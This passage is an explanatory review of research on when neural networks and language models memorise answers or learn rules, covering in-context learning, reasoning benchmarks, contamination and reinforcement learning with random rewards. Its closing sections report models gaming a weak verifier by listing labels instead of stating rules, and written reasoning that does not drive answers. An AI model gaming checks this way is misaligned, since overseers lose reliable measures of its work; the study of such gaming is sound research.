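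In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled characters and a ninth without a label. Three of the eight were of the same type as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each type also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 types. The network could label every training example correctly with either method.

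The researchers used two tests to tell the methods apart. In one, they gave familiar characters new, random labels in each input, so only the labels in the input could help. In the other, they left any matching character out of the input, so the network had to remember the label.

Accuracy on the test with random labels rose, then fell as training continued. Accuracy on the memory test rose slowly, and the training loss fell throughout. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the general method peaked, so its results did not include the decline.

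Singh and colleagues describe this as the opposite of grokking. As that comparison suggests, a moderate penalty on large weights preserved the general method throughout their training runs, but a stronger penalty brought the decline back. They concluded that matching characters in the input requires smaller weights than memorising labels. Varma and colleagues offered the same explanation, since their theory predicts that weight decay favours the more general circuit if there is enough data. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, using more types of character also slowed the decline.

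It is less clear why an unregularised network abandons a method that works. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never picks out a match perfectly, so relying on memorised labels can give a slightly lower loss. A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that the final method is a hybrid that uses both the input and memorised labels. The hybrid shares some circuitry with the general method, which could not develop quickly without it. The two methods therefore help each other early on and compete later.

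#### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied the same switch in three kinds of task. In one, the model saw coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicted the next colour. In another, it saw input-output pairs from a linear equation and predicted the output for a new input. The third was a labelling task. The urns, equations or labelled items came from a fixed collection, which the model could memorise even though the sequences were new at every training step.

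The researchers compared each model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor treats every sequence as coming from the collection used in training, while the general predictor allows for every possible urn or equation. Suppose there are only two training urns, with 90% and 10% red balls, and seven of the first ten balls drawn are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball a 90% chance of being red. The general predictor estimates the chance from the draws as (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. The memorising predictor is right if the balls come from the first training urn, but the general predictor is much closer if they come from a new urn with 70% red balls.

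With an intermediate number of tasks, meaning urns or equations, models first behaved like the general predictor and later like the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They write the log-odds that a model memorises as

log-odds = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − C,

where t is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the training loss of the memorising predictor is, and C is how much more complex that predictor is. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the model learns from data. Early in training, C dominates and the model prefers the simpler, general method. As t grows, the evidence that memorising fits better accumulates and eventually outweighs C. The switch comes at

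t* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. The memorising predictor has more to store, which raises C, and its advantage over the general predictor shrinks, which lowers ΔL. If α were 0.5, doubling C and halving ΔL would make t* 16 times as large. In the urn task, the time to the switch did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The switch may never happen if the two predictors become almost identical.

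The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and measuring the resulting size. With three fitted constants, their formula closely matched the models' predictions, explaining on average 97% of the variation in the linear-equation task. Networks with wider layers memorised more readily, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity. The weakest assumption is that compressed size reflects how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

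*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides evidence that the number of tasks matters. Its models settled on memorising when there were few tasks, but went directly to the general method when there were enough.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) disputes the idea that memorising and generalising are separate, competing methods. It argues that the general method is approximately the memorising one with only its low-degree terms. A model that has learned these terms but not the rest will generalise, because it has not yet finished fitting its training tasks. On this account, underfitting explains the early success on new tasks without a separate preference for simple methods.

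### What decides the order

The order depends on which solution the network learns faster and which one further training favours. These can differ, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Learned faster | Favoured by further training | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Rule | A late, real gain | Modular addition with weight decay and enough data |
| Memorised answers | Memorised answers | The rule does not take over | Modular addition below the critical dataset size |
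| Rule | Rule | Training and held-out accuracy rise together | Modular addition with most of the sums |
| Rule | Memorised answers | The rule gives way to memorisation | In-context tasks with an intermediate number of urns or equations |

Regularisation mainly affects which solution lasts, and it has most influence when the rule and the memorised answers fit the training data about equally well. A table of sums and the rule for addition both give every training answer correctly, so a preference for small weights can decide between them. In free generation, however, copying fits the training data better than the rule does. For the parity puzzle with groups of six and 4,096 training strings, a perfect rule learner spreads its probability over 2³⁰ strings, so its loss is 30 bits per training string, compared with 12 for a model that copies. Weight decay has to overcome that difference, which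 may be why it delayed copying in the next-token parity models but did not reverse the order.

More data makes memorising slower and less efficient, and both effects favour learning the rule. A more complex rule favours memorising, because the network takes longer to learn the rule and may not learn it before training ends, as happened with x³ + xy² + y. In modular division, larger networks speed up memorisation more than rule learning, so they are more likely to memorise first.

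Whether memorising or rule learning appears to come first also depends on the measurement. Judged by held-out accuracy, the model learns the rule for addition at about 10,000 passes, but the restricted loss begins to fall thousands of passes earlier. In the in-context tasks, a test on new sequences can be misleading if they come from the urns or equations used in training. A model that switches to memorising does better on that test, even though no sequence is repeated, while its predictions for new urns and equations get worse.

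## Reasoning problems in language models

Language models usually answer mathematics questions with a series of steps and a final answer, but most tests check only the final answer. A model that answers correctly may have worked the problem out or recalled a solution from its training data. That solution may come from the current training set or from pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of training on web text. Copying from the current training set cannot explain a late gain in accuracy on held-out questions, but recall from pretraining can, because those questions may have appeared in the pretraining data.

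### Correct answers before copying

Many different solutions can lead to the same answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, used this to distinguish solving from copying. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on written solutions from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Several of the fine-tuned models reached near-perfect accuracy on the training questions but differed widely in accuracy on test questions.

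On some training questions, a model first reached the right answer through steps that differed from the training solution, and only later reproduced that solution. On others, it gave wrong answers until it began to copy. To detect copying, the researchers measured the perplexity of the training solution,

perplexity = exp(−(log P) / n),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole solution and n is its number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain of every token. The researchers counted a solution as memorised once its perplexity fell to a threshold p or below.

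Pre-memorisation accuracy is the highest accuracy that the model reached on a training question while the perplexity was still above p. If the model's current accuracy is lower than that, the current accuracy counts instead. Here is an imaginary case with two training questions and p = 1.5:

| Pass through the data | Perplexity of both solutions | Accuracy on question A | Accuracy on question B |
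|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 100% | 100% |

The third pass does not count, because the model has memorised both solutions by then. Pre-memorisation accuracy is therefore 80% for A and 10% for B. The average of the two, 45%, is the estimate of the model's accuracy on new questions, although its training accuracy is 100%.

Kang and colleagues compared this average with test accuracy across runs with different learning rates, numbers of passes and, in most cases, dataset sizes. The two were close in value, and R² was high for each combination of model and dataset:

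| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MATH | 0.95 | 0.88 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the value of p that best predicted test accuracy for each combination. But for Llama on GSM8K, a threshold chosen using one to three runs also worked well on the other runs.

Pre-memorisation accuracy also helped to predict which individual answers were fragile. The researchers made the model begin its response with "First" or "We know that", which forced it to depart from the training solution. Accuracy fell, and much further on questions where pre-memorisation accuracy was low. They report this as a trend across groups of questions and give no R² for individual questions.

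Leaving out the later passes ensures that the correct answers counted are not from copied training solutions. But perplexity covers the whole solution, so a model could still have memorised the final answer and written new steps to go with it. It could also have recalled the answer from pretraining. GSM8K and MATH were public years before these models came out, so even the test accuracies may include some recall.

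### Changing a puzzle slightly

Another way to detect recall is to change a problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, did this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knaves". A knight cannot call himself a knave, so Bob is a knave. His statement is therefore false, so Ann must be a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Bob is the knight and Ann is the knave.

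The researchers' program replaced one statement, or part of one, and made sure that the solution changed. They then calculated a memorisation score:

score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved in both versions) / all puzzles.

This equals accuracy multiplied by the inconsistency ratio, which is the share of solved puzzles that the model gets wrong after the change. The score and the number of puzzles solved in both versions can rise together, as in this imaginary run with 100 training puzzles:

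| Stage | Solved | Solved in both versions | Inconsistency ratio | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 9 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Late | 90 | 40 | 56% | 0.50 |

Xie and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on puzzles with answers but no worked steps. The memorisation score on training puzzles rose, reaching about 0.5 for puzzles with eight people. Meanwhile, the inconsistency ratio fell and accuracy on new puzzles improved.

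A low rate of success on altered puzzles does not by itself prove memorisation. A model that had stored no puzzles but had a 60% chance of solving any one would solve about 60 out of 100, and both versions of about 36, for a score of 0.24. Scores on test puzzles provide a baseline for such unreliable solving, and scores on training puzzles were generally higher. The score also depends on how the puzzles are altered. When the researchers redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama's score reached about 0.8. They suggest that the model still assumed knights tell the truth, which is different from remembering particular puzzles.

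Results on new puzzles were stronger evidence that the models had learned something general. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, again with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model could not have achieved this by recalling whole puzzles. It also solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people, although it had trained only on larger ones. It may still have learned shortcuts rather than a complete method.

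These models are now old, and by 2024 OpenAI's o1 had already solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles without fine-tuning. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a model with a high memorisation score can also have learned something beyond what it memorised.

The training method affects the balance between memorisation and rule learning. *Logic-RL* (2025) applied the same memorisation score to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This training raised test accuracy with little or no increase in memorisation. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised the memorisation score quickly and test accuracy only slightly. But *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) argues that the difference depends on the data. In its simplified mathematical model, fine-tuning also generalises to new questions if the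 training solutions use the necessary methods often enough.

#### Altered mathematics problems

Researchers have made similar changes to standard mathematics benchmarks. According to *ReverseMath* (2026), GSM-Symbolic turns problems into templates with new numbers, and MATH-Perturb uses problems rewritten by people. These changes make a memorised number useless, but they usually keep the direction of the reasoning, so a model could still succeed by recalling the steps and inserting the new numbers. *ReverseMath* instead generates problems that reverse this direction.

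Newer models vary widely in how much accuracy they lose when a problem's text is changed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell much further for open-weight models, reaching zero for some models on certain transformations. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, so a large drop does not necessarily mean a model had memorised the original problems.

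A small drop in accuracy does not rule out recall either. These transformations change the text but not the mathematical problem, so a model that has memorised the original can still match the altered version to it and reproduce the answer. The Knights and Knaves test avoids this because its changes alter the solution.

### Reinforcement learning and recall from pretraining

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now a common way to train models to reason. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The model receives no written solutions to copy, so a gain on a separate test might seem to show better reasoning.

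*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that assumption. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

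In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining, so they showed it the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
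| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen could not complete problems from the 2025 benchmarks, as one would expect if the older problems had been in its pretraining data.

In the parity and grammar experiments, models began to copy after many passes through the training set, so a researcher could search that set for matches. With MATH-500, the model had probably memorised the problems before reinforcement learning, so a search of the reinforcement-learning data might find no match even if the model recalled every answer. Reinforcement learning would then raise accuracy by making the model more likely to use what it had already memorised.

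#### A test with new problems

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, to exclude problems a model might have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, in separate runs for five-step and ten-step expressions.

The answers often had many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost always have been zero. The researchers used a graded reward instead:

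r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (They also added a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid division by zero.) If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.002, or 0.798.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little improvement, especially on ten-step problems. With reversed rewards, performance collapsed.

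Because the expressions were new, the gain from correct rewards cannot have come from recalling particular problems. The reason random rewards failed is less clear, because the new task also differed from MATH-500 in other ways that might explain the failure. It involved only arithmetic, used a graded reward and required precise decimals. A closer control would use new competition problems of similar difficulty and the same all-or-nothing reward.

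Part of the MATH-500 gain also came from how the researchers formatted the questions. Qwen's base model did much worse when its input was wrapped in the official chat template, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Wu and colleagues treat this as a sign of recall, but a model that can solve problems would also improve as it adapted to the template.

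### Other explanations for gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit affects likely tokens less, which can give them a net advantage. Training would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

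Shao and colleagues suggest that what Qwen learned in pretraining includes writing computer code as part of its reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, such code appeared in about 65% of answers before reinforcement learning and more than 90% afterwards. Wu and colleagues think that clipping mainly strengthens memorised answers. Both groups agree that the ability came from pretraining, but only Wu and colleagues attribute it to knowledge of the test problems.

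#### Stronger models may benefit more

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards several times and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the correction due to clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. The runs without clipping are better evidence than this comparison of sizes, because the rest of the update has a random sign and tends to cancel over many updates, whereas a small bias from clipping can accumulate.

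The researchers argue that random rewards improve strong models even without contamination. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping, before the run became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain, although it may also have seen the test problems.

So the effect is not unique to Qwen, but contamination could still explain it. Chen and colleagues state that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. A better test would be to train a strong model with random rewards and evaluate it on problems written after its pretraining ended.

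Their mathematical explanation is also incomplete. If a model writes G solutions and n are correct, random rewards reduce the total signal favouring the correct ones by an average of n(G − n)/G. For G = 16, this loss is 4 when eight solutions are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so a strong model loses less, but the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct. In every case the loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the average signal is zero. The formula may help to explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

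#### Evidence from inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As they trained it with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

The researchers then studied questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They restored part of layers 18 to 20 to its state before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. The change in those layers therefore contributed specifically to the gains on MATH-500, the older benchmark.

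This supports the recall account but does not show that recall explains most of the gain. Yan and colleagues classified questions as leaked because the model's answers had changed from wrong to right, but better reasoning or chance can also cause that change. The original model scored 78% on the same MATH-500 questions in this test, so it could already answer many of them at least some of the time. Yan and colleagues also classified MinervaMath questions as leaked, although Qwen could complete almost none of those problems in Wu and colleagues' test.

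In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues weakened certain neurons only when a detector found signs of recall. This removed 19 of the 128 correct MATH-500 answers that the model had gained in training and left results on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench unchanged. The other 109 could involve recall that the intervention did not block, or they could have another cause.

#### Answers in a new format

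A model can also gain points by writing the same answers in a different place, because many evaluation programs look for the final answer inside a box command. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared models with about seven billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using three non-mathematical multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points when the outputs were scored with public code, but 4.0 points when Lyu rescored them with a program that also recognised answers in ordinary text. About 82% of the reported improvement came from the change in format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that some published gains arise because researchers underestimated the original models.

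Rereading saved outputs rules out this explanation without further training, but it cannot show whether the remaining gain comes from reasoning or recall. Format also matters less in other settings. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the models in Lyu's study already boxed nearly all their answers before training, so almost none of the gain measured by programs that read only the box came from format. The same was true of multiple-choice results for two larger, 32-billion-parameter models.

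In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still listed clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for gains from random rewards. It notes that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The studies do agree that almost any reward can appear useful if the benchmark is older than the model.

### Fitting the training reward

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also overfit their training problems. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) repeatedly replaced the weight changes made during training with a much simpler version. The model could still do well on the test set, although its training rewards stayed relatively low. Part of a high training reward may therefore come from gains that are specific to the training problems and aren't needed to solve new ones.

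One way to limit such memorisation is to restrict how much training can change the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses the update to as little as one trainable number, and uses this to calculate guarantees about performance on new problems. One number cannot store the answers to thousands of training problems, but it could still make a model more likely to recall answers from pretraining, so the test problems must also be new to the original model.

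Average accuracy can hide which problems improved. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on a mixture of problems mainly improves performance on the easier ones. Training on hard problems brings a modest overall gain but does the most to extend what a model can solve. Prolonged training on them can make the model forget how to solve easier ones. Average accuracy could therefore stay flat while a model progresses on hard problems, or rise mostly because the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

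### Rules or lists of answers

A model cannot recall the answers to new problems, but it can still exploit a weak checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can instead answer "train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west", and a checker that only compares labels accepts both answers.

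The second answer, known as instance enumeration, copies its labels from the question rather than from the training set or pretraining, so the method works just as well on a new problem. To detect it, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that names train 0 fails. Some lists were worded as rules, such as one in which a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars.

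Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 listed labels in four of them, GPT-5 mini in more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 nano in 368. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a rule that still worked after renaming in only 3% of cases, but a checker that compared labels would have scored it at about 77%. GPT-5 mini produced more genuine solutions and more lists of labels when it reasoned more.

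None of the models trained without checker-based rewards produced such lists. This suggests that training with a checker may lead to enumeration, but the models also differed in other ways, and the researchers had to infer how OpenAI trained its models. Training with a checker does not always have this effect. OLMo-3 32B produced no lists, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning, produced 13.

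A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. One received rewards from the checker that compared only labels, and the other from a checker that renamed the objects. In the first copy's run, the rewards under both checkers rose together until about step 250. The label-only reward then kept rising while the reward under renaming levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the second copy's run.

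The late gain in the first run therefore came largely from listing labels, even though the model was not copying training examples. The experiment used one type of puzzle and one model size, so the timing may differ with other puzzles or model sizes.

The renaming test misses some substitutes for a rule. It changes the names of trains and cars but keeps their properties, such as colour and length. A model could therefore pass the test by describing each eastbound train by its full set of properties and joining the descriptions with "or". Such a list might fail on a new train, so testing the proposed rule on new trains would expose the problem if they differed enough from the originals.

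A model can also succeed at a task that depends on a rule by retrieving examples it saw earlier in the same task. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that models may do this in text games whose rules players had to work out. Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people.

A model's written reasoning is not enough to show whether it copied an answer or applied a rule. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained models on tasks with automatically checked answers, then tested whether the written steps could be checked and whether they affected the final answer. On some tasks, such as advanced geometry, training tended to improve both. But rewarding only the final answer does not guarantee either, so a model can answer correctly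 even when its written reasoning had little effect on the answer.
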